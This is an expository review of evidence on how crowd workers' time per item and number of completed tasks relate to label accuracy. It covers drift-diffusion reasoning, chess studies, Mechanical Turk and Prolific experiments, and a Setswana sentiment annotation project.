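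The time–agreement relation concerns agreement with the consensus, which usually rises with accuracy. Suppose the consensus on a two-way question is right with probability *c* and mistakes are independent. A worker with accuracy *p* then agrees with the consensus with probability *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), which rises with *p* whenever *c* is above one half. If the consensus is right 90% of the time, the baseline worker agrees with it 80% of the time, the hasty one 68% and the skilled one 89%.

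Now give one cautious worker and one hasty worker the same two photos, one easy and one hard:

| | Easy photo (*v* = 2) | Hard photo (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious worker (*a* = 1) | 0.98 accurate, time 0.48 | 0.88 accurate, time 0.76 |
| Hasty worker (*a* = 0.5) | 0.88 accurate, time 0.19 | 0.73 accurate, time 0.23 |

The slower worker is more accurate on both photos, but each worker is less accurate on the photo that takes them longer. Time and accuracy are therefore positively related across workers and negatively related across photos. Dividing the times by each worker's median shows the relation across photos, and dividing them by each photo's median shows the relation across workers.

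Across workers, accuracy and mean time are positively correlated when workers differ mostly in caution, and negatively correlated when they differ mostly in skill. For four workers who label the same kind of item and have the four combinations of drift (1 or 2) and barrier (0.5 or 1) in the table, the correlation is +0.42. If the barriers are 0.9 and 1 instead, it is −0.87. Removing hasty workers can therefore reverse the sign, which is a reason to expect a different relation after screening.

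Experimenters can make people more or less cautious by changing how long they have to answer. In *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task*, researchers assigned 400 people to eleven groups with different average deadlines, mostly between 0.2 and 2.5 seconds, for judging the movement of dots. Groups with longer deadlines were slower and more accurate. The same pattern can appear without a deadline. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, a study of how well people compare quantities, found that slower participants tended to be more accurate, even though researchers in that field had treated speed and accuracy as signs of the same ability.

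Crowd workers showed this pattern too in Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Sánchez (2021), *An experimental characterization of workers’ behavior and accuracy in crowdsourced tasks*. In each of three tasks, 100 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States answered questions about networks of red and black dots, with no screening or checks. The correlation between a worker's total time and accuracy was 0.23 when workers said which colour was more common, 0.50 when they could accept an answer supposedly given by most earlier workers, and 0.39 when they had to count all the dots.

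In Phrase Detectives, by contrast, wrong answers took longer than right ones, averaging 12.8 seconds against 10.1. Chamberlain and O'Reilly used phrases on which two experts agreed and compared players' right and wrong answers to the same phrase, so the phrase's length and difficulty can't explain the gap. The players in this sample were mostly keen early users, testers and colleagues of the developers. They had little reason to rush, so they probably differed more in skill than in caution. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits both this result and the opposite one among paid, unscreened workers.

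Professional chess gives the clearest evidence on comparisons across items. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between strong players. It used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move in each position, and compared each player only with themselves in the same game. For each extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance that they played the best one was 2.3 percentage points lower.

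The players took longer over complex positions and over positions where the best move was only slightly better than the next best, so they would not necessarily have done better by moving sooner. When the researchers adjusted for both kinds of difficulty and for the time left on the clock, the figure fell to 1.6 points. Some of that remainder probably reflects difficulty that the program's measures don't capture, since a position can be easy for Stockfish but baffling for a person. For the same amount of thinking time, players with more time left on the clock also chose slightly better moves.

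Sunde and colleagues found that the link between long thought and worse moves was stronger in complex positions. This is weak evidence for their suggestion that longer thought does not help to find the best move there, because the players chose when to think for longer. The pattern also reversed when the researchers measured how much worse a move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best.

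The model explains the main result without assuming that longer thinking makes answers worse. A person who decides quickly usually had strong evidence, while slow decisions are more often hard ones. This effect disappears when the item and the worker are held fixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice and the time are then independent in the basic model. If the same worker could judge the same photo a hundred times, with a fresh mind each time, the slow answers would be right as often as the quick ones.

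*Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relation between the extra time a person took and their accuracy. Time was usually a weak predictor of whether an answer was right. Most requesters have this kind of data, in which people set their own pace and nobody has controlled how hard the items are.

### Random clicks and shortcuts

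In the model, even a hasty worker looks at the item, but some real workers answer without looking. Boag and colleagues mention that when Ratcliff and Hendrickson repeated several classic experiments online, almost half the participants in one of them made a significant number of fast guesses.

Random clicking and a low barrier can produce similar averages. A worker who clicks at random on 30% of two-way items and works like the baseline on the rest is right about 77% of the time and looks fast on average. An analyst can tell the two apart by sorting the answers by time. The random clicker's quickest answers are right only half the time, while a worker with a low barrier does better than chance at every speed. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* notes that researchers often find the time below which accuracy is no better than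 chance and discard everything faster. A requester with enough gold labels could do the same.

Psychologists once considered whether people trade accuracy for speed only by guessing more often when they have to hurry. Heitz describes an experiment by Swensson that counts against this. People judged which of two rectangles was longer, and Swensson separated likely guesses from real attempts. A mixture of guesses and highly accurate answers explained the results when the judgment was easy, but when it was hard, accuracy still varied with response time after he removed the likely guesses.

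Shortcuts are harder to detect than random clicks, because the worker's answers depend on the item. Christoforou and colleagues showed workers two drawings of the same network, which had 59 black dots and 55 red ones. In one drawing, the red dots were bunched in the middle and stood out. Far fewer than half the workers correctly said which colour was more common in that drawing, compared with about half for the other. Random clicking would have produced about half right on both, so many workers must have glanced at the middle and answered "red".

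The basic model fits this case poorly because it assumes that drift stays constant during a decision. A glance at the misleading drawing gives evidence for the wrong answer, and counting the dots gives evidence for the right one, so the drift changes direction partway through. If everyone takes the same shortcut, the consensus will be wrong and the quick workers will agree with it.

A shortcut can also be a sign of expertise. Sunde and colleagues left out each player's first fifteen moves because professionals study and memorise openings. A move from memory is almost instant and usually good, though the player makes it without deliberating at the board. A worker who has seen hundreds of near-identical spam posts can label the next one in much the same way.

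### Judgments that take minutes

The model describes one uninterrupted decision with one response. Boag and colleagues report that some experts recommend it only for tasks with an average time below about 1.5 seconds, because longer decisions are more likely to involve several stages. They also cite studies in which the model worked well for slower and more realistic tasks, including some that took up to 10 seconds. In those studies, harder items still lowered the drift, and instructions to hurry lowered the barrier. Choosing a simple label such as "acceptable" or "inappropriate" often takes no more than 10 seconds.

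Comparing two long chatbot answers is a different kind of task because it involves several steps. A worker reads the question and both answers, perhaps looks up a fact or rereads a paragraph, and then decides. Each step may have its own drift and stopping point, and a worker can hurry one step while taking care over another. A worker who reads everything closely and then chooses quickly can take the same total time as one who skims both answers and takes a long time to choose.

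*A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) examined how the rate at which a decision-maker earns rewards varies with their level of caution. The rate has one peak when the decision has a single stage, but two in the paper's two-stage example. A fast worker and a slow one could therefore each be at a peak, where small changes of pace would make them worse off.

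The chess moves often took minutes. The model would predict the negative relation between time and accuracy across positions, but so would many other theories, because people tend to be slower and less accurate when a problem is hard. Finding this relation is therefore a much weaker test of the model than fitting it to the full spread of times and errors. For judgments this long, the model is useful for explaining why the sign of the relation can change, but a requester shouldn't put a worker's times into the formulas and treat the resulting *a* and *v* as measurements of caution and skill.

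Even for short tasks, such measurements need more data than many workers provide. Boag and colleagues recommend about 200 decisions per person in each condition, with errors on 5% to 35% of them, and timing each decision from when the item appears to when the person responds. A platform that records only when a worker accepted and submitted a batch of 20 photos can't provide the response time for each photo.

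## Time per item and label quality in the general crowd

In the drift-diffusion model, slow workers do better than fast ones when a crowd varies mostly in caution, and worse when it varies mostly in skill. Real crowds vary in both. In crowds with light screening or none, slower workers usually do slightly better, though the difference almost disappears in the largest study.

### Comparing slow workers with fast ones

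In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) hired 674 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with an approval rate of at least 98% on at least 1,000 tasks. The workers watched household videos, about 30 seconds long and played at double speed, and ticked every action they saw. In the fullest version of the task, they had 52 questions to read for each video. The researchers measured *recall*, the share of the actions in a video that a worker ticked, against labels that came with the videos. They measured *precision*, the share of a worker's ticks that were right, by having other workers try to find each ticked action in the video.

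Washington and colleagues measured label quality less directly. Their workers answered 13 questions about each child in a set of short videos. The researchers fed these answers into a statistical model, which they had trained on clinicians' score sheets, to estimate whether each child had autism. They scored each worker by the average probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.

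The largest study is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was right. Experts had supplied gold labels.

| Task and workers | Measure of quality | Correlation with time |
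|---|---|---|
| Household videos, 674 workers | Recall | 0.227 |
| Household videos, 674 workers | Precision | 0.036 |
| Autism videos, 56 workers in Bangladesh | Probability of correct diagnosis | 0.326 |
| Autism videos, 23 workers in Kenya | Probability of correct diagnosis | 0.191 (not significant) |
| Autism videos, 25 workers in the Philippines | Probability of correct diagnosis | 0.193 (not significant) |
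| Emissions tables, 2,784 workers | Accuracy | below 0.04 |

These correlations are small. If time and recall both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.227 means that the slower of two randomly chosen workers has the higher recall about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Bangladeshi figure gives about 61%, and a correlation of 0.04 gives about 51%.

Even the 0.227 may overstate how much care matters. In the video task, ticking a box such as "interacting with a book" opened further questions about what the person did with the book. Workers who spotted more actions therefore had more questions to answer, so some of their extra time was a result of finding more actions rather than the cause.

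The results from the three groups in the autism study don't really contradict each other. With only 23 workers, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the Bangladeshi result. When Washington and colleagues pooled all three groups, the correlation was 0.358, higher than in any one country. But average scores also differed by country, from 63% in Bangladesh to 73% in the Philippines. If the Filipino workers also took longer, pooling would raise the correlation without making time a better guide within any country. The two-minute minimum per video also excluded the fastest work, and perhaps the clearest cases of haste.

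Beck and colleagues found that right and wrong answers took the same average time, 55 seconds. But when they sorted workers into four groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate. Sorting into groups limits the influence of a few people who left the task open for an hour, which may be why a relation appeared. The slower workers caught more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct figures. Four of the seven tables that counted towards accuracy contained an error, so a greater tendency to answer "incorrect" would raise a worker's accuracy even without better judgment. Seven yes-or-no answers also measure accuracy only crudely, which weakens any correlation, but even a true correlation twice as large as the measured one would be tiny.

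Time seems to matter even less among unpaid volunteers, who have little reason to rush. In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, volunteers each scored 600 images of dried plants. Some finished in 25 minutes and at least one took over 160, but time had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.602). A second study, on the volunteer site Notes from Nature, also found no significant effect (p = 0.261).

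Whether better workers are faster or slower can also depend on the task. *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* compared workers who got at least 60% of test questions right with workers who didn't, on two jobs involving images of stained tissue. When labelling whole images, the workers who passed averaged 32 seconds per image and the others 149. When labelling the cell nuclei in each image, those who passed took longer, 306 seconds compared with 207. Labelling nuclei is laborious, so a worker can save a lot of time by doing it badly. Labelling a whole image takes little effort, and the slow workers on that job may have been confused or away from the screen.

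### Comparing quick answers with slow ones

Workers usually take longer on the answers they get wrong. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed CIFAR-10H, a set of more than 500,000 labels from Mechanical Turk workers who sorted small, blurry pictures into ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". On average, 2,425 workers spent longer on their wrong answers than on their right ones, while only 118 spent longer on their right answers.

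As with the chess moves, this is probably because some pictures are harder than others, so the pattern doesn't help a requester decide which workers to keep. It does suggest that pictures with unusually slow answers may need more labels. There are exceptions, since Venanzi and colleagues found that slower judgments were better on some items and worse on others.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

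Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied one small labelling project. Three university students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They first trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven batches of 500. Each student labelled every tweet, chose when to work, and could not see the others' labels. The university paid them by the hour, so unlike most crowd workers they earned no more per hour by going faster.

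The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%. Kappa was 0.76 over the whole project, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

The students also sped up, with the median gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The faster pace doesn't seem to explain the fall in their agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their pace had levelled off. The gaps were also almost the same whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed or all three differed. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelling techniques of social influence also became significantly faster between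 two rounds while their agreement barely changed.

In the comparison between tweets, quick labels on easy tweets could hide the effect of quick, careless labels on hard ones. The study also has only three annotators, too few to show whether slower annotators agree more with the consensus.

What did predict agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
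|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Two students gave the same label about 98% of the time in the top row and 72% in the bottom one. They almost never used "mixed" or "indeterminate", so chance agreement was nearer 38% than 20%. Correcting for this would lower the 0.65 to about 0.55 and leave the 0.98 almost unchanged.

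Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar idea of where the boundaries between labels lie. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and expect that annotators would agree much more on the same tweets under a better schedule.

Another possible explanation for the 0.98 is the batch. In the first two batches, the students labelled the same tweet less than a day apart on average, compared with over 20 days in the last. The early batches also came soon after training, while the later ones coincided with tests and deadlines. The table pools all the batches, so much of the gap between its top and bottom rows could reflect fresh training or tired students. Comparing tweets within the same batch would separate these explanations. The batch probably doesn't fully explain the 0.98,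 though, because kappa for the first batch as a whole was only 0.92.

The students may also have been working side by side. If three people start a batch together and one takes a second longer per tweet than another, those two are a minute apart after 60 tweets. Many tweets should then fall between one minute and one hour, but only 120 did, compared with 901 under a minute. The students seem to have kept in step for long stretches, unless the software saved their labels in groups. People who keep in step are often in the same room or on the same call, where they can easily discuss a difficult tweet even if their labels are hidden from each other on screen. However, Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the labelling as independent, and nothing in their data shows that anyone conferred.

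Agreement of 98% is also surprisingly high for this task. Most of the students' disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", a boundary the researchers consider ambiguous because political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic. Independent readers should differ on some of those tweets. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that high agreement shows only that annotators are consistent, and that tight deadlines can raise it by encouraging superficial judgments. The Setswana study compared the students' labels only with each other, so it can't show whether the 901 tweets have better labels or just more uniform ones.

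As the project went on, the students also more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was steady for two of the students, who also produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

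The students may have stopped thinking about each tweet, but runs of this length could occur even if they hadn't. An average run of 1.8 means that the next label repeats the last one about 44% of the time. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. In random order, that mix would produce repeats about 38% of the time and an average run of 1.6. The difference could come from a batch with a higher share of neutral tweets, or from a student who had started labelling every doubtful tweet neutral. If the students did stop thinking, working time was a poor way to detect it, because their pace had levelled off before the long runs became common.

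### When the researcher sets the pace

These comparisons can't show what would happen if the same people worked faster. To find that out, a researcher has to control the time per item, for example by randomly assigning some workers a second and others a tenth of a second. Differences in skill should then roughly even out between the groups.

Lim and colleagues varied how long people could look at the pictures of dogs they were labelling. They recruited 30 people in the United States through Prolific, trained them to recognise ten breeds, and admitted only those who identified at least 27 of 30 test pictures. Each person then labelled 250 pictures. Each picture disappeared after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, depending on the person's group, and a rapid series of meaningless images followed to stop people from studying an afterimage. People could take as long as they liked to answer.

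| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Pictures on which three people reached a two-thirds majority | Accuracy of those majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 88.3% | 161 of 250 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 ms | 97.8% | 212 of 250 | 99.95% |
| 2,500 ms | 96.0% | 203 of 250 | 100% |

The average accuracies count two very similar terrier breeds as one. Increasing the time per item from 0.1 to 1 second raised accuracy by more than nine points, but accuracy was slightly lower at 2.5 seconds. That drop may be chance, since each group had only ten people. It may also be due to boredom, since nobody could answer before the time was up and four people in the 2.5-second group complained that it was too slow.

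The majority labels were almost perfect at every speed, which Lim and colleagues take as evidence that a consensus protects quality when people have little time. But the labels were this accurate partly because the hard pictures didn't get one. At 100 milliseconds, 89 of the 250 pictures had no sufficient majority, compared with 38 at one second. A requester would have to pay for more labels on those pictures or leave them unlabeled. The shortest viewing time reduced accuracy most when the dog was small in the frame, to 69% from 95% at one second.

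Text takes longer to judge. For his doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena asked workers whom the platform CrowdFlower rated highly to judge how relevant documents were to a search topic. He used kappa to measure how well the workers' combined labels agreed with experts' labels. In one experiment, the documents disappeared after a set time. Kappa for American workers was 0.39 with three seconds, 0.51 with seven, 0.52 with 15 and 0.43 with 30. Everyone began with the 30-second documents and ended with the three-second ones, so kappa was probably lower at 30 seconds because the workers were still learning the task.

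Maddalena then gave new workers a single time limit for all their documents and compared them with workers who had judged the same documents without one. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.50 for both Americans and Indians, whether the limit was 15 seconds, 30 seconds or none. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), a shorter account of the research, reports that time limits improved quality, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. American workers with a 15-second limit did agree better with a second, older set of expert labels. But the gain is not consistent across countries or sets of labels, so the safer conclusion is that a moderate limit saved time without lowering label quality.

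In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers pictures so quickly that mistakes were unavoidable. Their Mechanical Turk workers had a 96% approval rate, had completed more than 10,000 tasks and had passed a practice round. Each worker watched a stream of pictures, shown for 100 milliseconds each, and pressed a key when they saw a target such as a dog. The researchers told workers in the instructions that they would miss some.

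By the time a worker presses the key, the dog has gone. In a test with coloured dots, the average delay was 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92, so the dog was probably about four pictures back, give or take one. The researchers correct for this in three steps:

1. They spread the weight of each key press over several pictures, following a bell curve centred on the typical delay. With the figures above, the likeliest picture gets roughly 40% of the weight and each of its neighbours about 24%.
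2. They show the same pictures to other workers in a different random order. A picture of a chair that followed the dog in one stream is usually nowhere near a dog in the next.
3. They add up the weights. The dog collects weight from most workers and the chair from perhaps one, so a threshold on the total separates them.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 pictures for each of three searches: dogs, people riding motorcycles and people eating breakfast. Workers who set their own pace took 1.7 seconds per picture, so three of them took a combined 5.1 seconds. Five workers watching the stream took a combined half a second per picture. Precision was 0.97 with both methods, but recall fell from 0.96 to 0.81 with the stream. With ten workers on the stream, recall returned to 0.96, and the total working time was a fifth of that for the three self-paced workers.

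Extra workers can make up for misses because different people tend to make different mistakes, but they help less with misses that most people make. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to press the key for pictures *without* a dog, recall was 0.31 at 100 milliseconds per picture, and reaching 0.90 required slowing the stream to 500 milliseconds. This task takes longer because a viewer has to search the whole picture to be sure there is no dog, whereas a dog that is present can catch the eye at once.

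Rushing people in this experiment made them miss things but did not make them report things that weren't there. The video study, which did not control workers' pace, found a similar pattern, with time related to recall but hardly at all to precision. Fast work is therefore a bigger problem for requesters who need a complete list of what is in each item than for those who only need the labels they receive to be correct.

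A bonus for accuracy can also slow people down. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people on Prolific whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to wheelchair users. A random half could earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. The bonus raised the average time per picture by 27%, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds, but accuracy rose only from 78.2% to 80.1%.

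Better instructions raised accuracy far more, with less extra time. Workers with detailed rules took 15% longer than workers with a one-sentence definition (2.95 seconds against 2.56) and were right 85.6% of the time instead of 74.9%. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because one of the researchers used those same rules to set the right answers. A worker who had never read that a ramp needs a handrail would be marked wrong for a sensible answer. Even so, workers with an incomplete version of the rules took about as long as those with the full version but scored only 76.8%, so extra time is of little use to workers who don't know what to look for.

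### Very fast work and ordinary variation

In both sets of experiments with several time limits, quality improved steeply as the limit got longer and then levelled off. This helps to explain why the correlations among workers are so weak, since most people who choose their own pace already take long enough that further differences in time hardly matter. Most of the loss in quality comes from the few who work too fast. Sigurdsson and colleagues drew much the same conclusion from their 674 workers. They looked for outliers by hand and barred bad workers from further tasks, then ignored the remaining differences in speed.

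In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 120 unscreened CrowdFlower workers to judge 30 documents each. Everyone who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds per document, had an accuracy below 80%. Half of the workers had a set in which 90% of the documents were irrelevant, and the fastest of them scored below the 90% they would have got by marking everything "irrelevant". Most of the workers who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds had accuracies from 60% to 100%. A minimum time would therefore have removed some poor workers but missed many others with low accuracy.

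Very slow work can be a warning sign too. When workers in Maddalena's study had no time limit, their labels matched the experts' best if they spent between about 5 and 25 seconds on a document, and matched less well if they were much faster or slower.

The useful minimum time per item depends on the task, from well under a second for recognising a dog to many seconds for judging a document, so a limit taken from another project is close to a guess. For reading tasks, the length of the text is a rough guide. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words. Reading both stories at four words a second takes about 225 seconds, but the annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept an unusually fast annotator because that person's pace was steady and because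 removing their ratings changed the results no more than removing a slower annotator's. But a person who skims every story can also keep a steady pace, and agreement in the group was low, so removing any one member might have had a similar effect. Including a few pairs in which one story was plainly worse would have been a better check.

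## Volume of completed work and label quality

Time per item describes how someone works, while volume determines their share of the finished dataset. A careless worker who quits after ten minutes does almost no damage, but one who stays for a month can supply a tenth of the labels.

### Why a few workers do most of the work

Workers on crowdsourcing platforms can stop whenever they like. In *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017) studied 27 million tasks from a commercial marketplace. More than half of its roughly 70,000 workers were active on only one day, and together they did 2.4% of the tasks. The busiest 10% of workers did more than 80% of the tasks.

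Work on Mechanical Turk was similarly concentrated. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019), Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues used records from TurkPrime, a service for running studies on the site. About 72% of workers had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks, and they did 12% of the work, while the most active 5.7% did 42%.

Robinson and colleagues give three possible reasons why experienced workers do so many of the tasks: they spend more time on the site, they use software that grabs good tasks quickly, and requesters exclude newcomers by requiring a minimum number of completed tasks. The researchers think this requirement matters most, but their own experiment suggests otherwise. When they opened a survey to everyone, 97% of participants still had more than 100 completed tasks, and 63% had at least 5,000. People who are on the site all day probably reach most new tasks first, with or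 without a requirement.

When volumes are this uneven, the quality of a dataset can be very different from that of its average worker. Suppose ten people label 1,000 photos. One labels 910 with 95% accuracy, and the other nine label ten each with 70% accuracy. The average worker is 72.5% accurate, but about 93% of the labels are right. If the prolific worker were instead right 70% of the time and the others 95%, the average worker would be 92.5% accurate, but only about 72% of the labels would be right.

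In general,

accuracy of the average label = accuracy of the average worker + Cov(volume, accuracy) / average volume.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when prolific workers are more accurate than the rest and negative when they are less accurate. The two averages are equal only if Cov is zero.

In *Hybrid curation of gene–mutation relations combining automated extraction and crowdsourcing* (Burger, Doughty and colleagues, 2014), Mechanical Turk workers read medical abstracts and judged whether the text linked a highlighted gene to a highlighted mutation. To qualify, they needed a 95% approval rate and at least four right answers on a five-question test. Of the 24 workers, one judged all 1,354 items and another judged a single item.

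Judgments matched the experts' gold labels 73.7% of the time. The average worker with at least ten judgments was right 68.1% of the time, hardly better than the 65.6% from always answering "no". Workers with at least 100 judgments averaged 75.8%. Burger and colleagues blame the low worker average on people who submitted only a handful of judgments. But the 68.1% already excludes the seven people who submitted fewer than ten, so workers with 10 to 99 judgments must have done badly too.

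### Three reasons why prolific workers might be better

In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to highlight every disease mentioned in medical abstracts. The workers had to score at least 80% on a test about the instructions. The researchers compared the workers' highlights with experts' and gave each worker an *F score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). They counted only exact matches, so a worker who highlighted "breast cancer" got no credit if the experts had highlighted "early onset breast cancer".

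| Workers | Number | Mean F score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 145 | 0.764 | 0.130 |
| More than ten abstracts | 80 | 0.767 | 0.078 |
| 100 or more abstracts | 23 | 0.791 | 0.078 |

Good and colleagues describe this as a weak positive correlation between volume and quality. The averages imply that the 57 workers who did more than ten but fewer than 100 abstracts scored about 0.757, compared with about 0.760 for the 65 who did ten or fewer. All of the advantage therefore comes from the 23 most prolific workers, and a gap of 0.034 between groups this small could easily be chance.

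If the link between volume and quality is real, it could come from practice, with workers improving as they do more. It could also arise without anyone improving, if poor workers give up or the requester blocks them, leaving them with low totals. Or it could come from self-selection, if people who find the task easy or interesting choose to do more of it.

Requesters should keep everyone working if practice improves labels. If quality rises with volume only because poor workers leave, they should instead check workers early, since extra experience does not improve labels.

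The order of each worker's labels can help separate these explanations, which totals and averages can't do. If workers improve with practice, those who labeled at least 200 abstracts should be more accurate on their 200th than on their tenth. If instead the less accurate workers quit early, they should already be less accurate than the others in their first ten abstracts, and nobody's accuracy should rise afterwards.

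Self-selection can produce the same pattern as departure, so the requester also needs to know why people stopped. Useful records include rejections, blocks, any score a worker saw just before leaving, and the number of people who opened the task and closed it without answering. The clearest test for an effect of practice is to randomly assign people different amounts of work and make sure nearly all of them finish.

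In the disease study, blocking explains very little, because Good and colleagues blocked only one worker. Practice may have contributed. Everyone began with four training abstracts and saw their mistakes after each one, and these early attempts seem to have counted towards the averages. They would have had the most effect on the averages of people who did few abstracts.

Räbiger (2018), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers’ Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, came closer to an ideal test. Volunteers at a Turkish and a German university each labelled a fixed set of 50 or 150 tweets about a US presidential debate. The time they took per tweet fell quickly, then levelled off after about 20 tweets for people with 50 and about 40 for people with 150.

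Räbiger also trained simple programs to predict each person's labels from other tweets they had labelled. The programs did better when trained on late labels than on early ones. This suggests that people became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, since someone can apply the wrong rule consistently. People with more tweets to label took twice as long to settle down, which is odd because the task was the same. Räbiger suspects the progress bar was the cause, because it moved further with each tweet for people who had only 50. Part of the change in speed may therefore have come from motivation instead of learning.

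### Months of the same task

The best evidence on long-term practice comes from Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. They followed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with a 95% approval rate, through three jobs lasting three to nine months. Workers described parts of images in one job, wrote questions and answers about images in another, and verified other people's questions and answers in the third. The busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work in each job.

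The researchers then looked at everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours, and compared their work at the start and at the end:

| Job | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

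"Accuracy" here is based on majority votes, not gold labels. For the two writing jobs, it is the share of a worker's sentences or questions that other workers voted correct. For verification, it is the share of a worker's votes that matched the majority of three. That majority apparently included the worker's own vote, which would make the figure too high. The majority votes seem reliable, since they matched the researchers' own judgment on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000.

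As these workers gained experience, their accuracy stayed flat, but the time per verification fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, so they completed about a third more verifications per hour. They may have become both more skilled and less cautious, or just quicker at reading and clicking.

Some of the writers also took a shortcut, drifting into generic text that would suit almost any image. Hata and colleagues detected this by measuring the share of two-word sequences that were unique in each person's writing. About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions fell far below the average, though these percentages depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. The accuracy scores did not reveal this habit because a generic sentence is usually true. When workers only give labels, the nearest equivalent is a long run of identical answers, like those in the Setswana data.

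The comparison covers only people who stayed for 100 tasks, so it can't show why others left. It could also miss quick learning at the start, since a single verification task contained 50 votes and Räbiger's volunteers reached a steady pace in fewer than 50 tweets.

To study worker departure, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,134 workers verified image descriptions. Each task included three attention checks, such as the description "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers randomly assigned each worker a pass mark of 96% or 70% on their last 30 checks. Half of the workers could see their score.

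Workers in all four groups averaged between 93% and 95%, with no significant difference between groups. The pass mark affected who stayed, however. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and faced the 96% mark, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Nearly everyone with the 70% mark carried on.

This is strong evidence that workers left instead of becoming more careful. But the 96% pass mark also drove out some good workers. It allowed only one mistake in 30 checks, and a worker with 95.5% accuracy, the median in the researchers' pilot study, makes two or more about 39% of the time. A strict pass mark on a small number of checks will lose many good workers through bad luck.

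Stable quality makes early checks useful. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, a worker's average on the first five predicted their accuracy at the end with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the crowd's average for everyone. Five tasks contained 70 questions and answers, so a requester can learn a good deal about a worker from an hour's work or less.

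### Past task counts as an entry requirement

Many requesters screen workers by volume, admitting only those with thousands of approved tasks on the platform. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* collected workers' own reports of how long they took to reach 5,000 approved tasks. The median was 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours for someone working 20 hours a week. Newcomers spend that time on badly paid tasks because better-paying requesters often exclude them.

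The study then tested whether the requirement improves quality. It sorted American workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks. Most groups had about 15 people for each of two tasks, one of which was to find every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. Among workers with an approval rate of at least 99%, those with more approved tasks did better. Among workers below 99%, fewer than a quarter did well, regardless of how many approved tasks they had.

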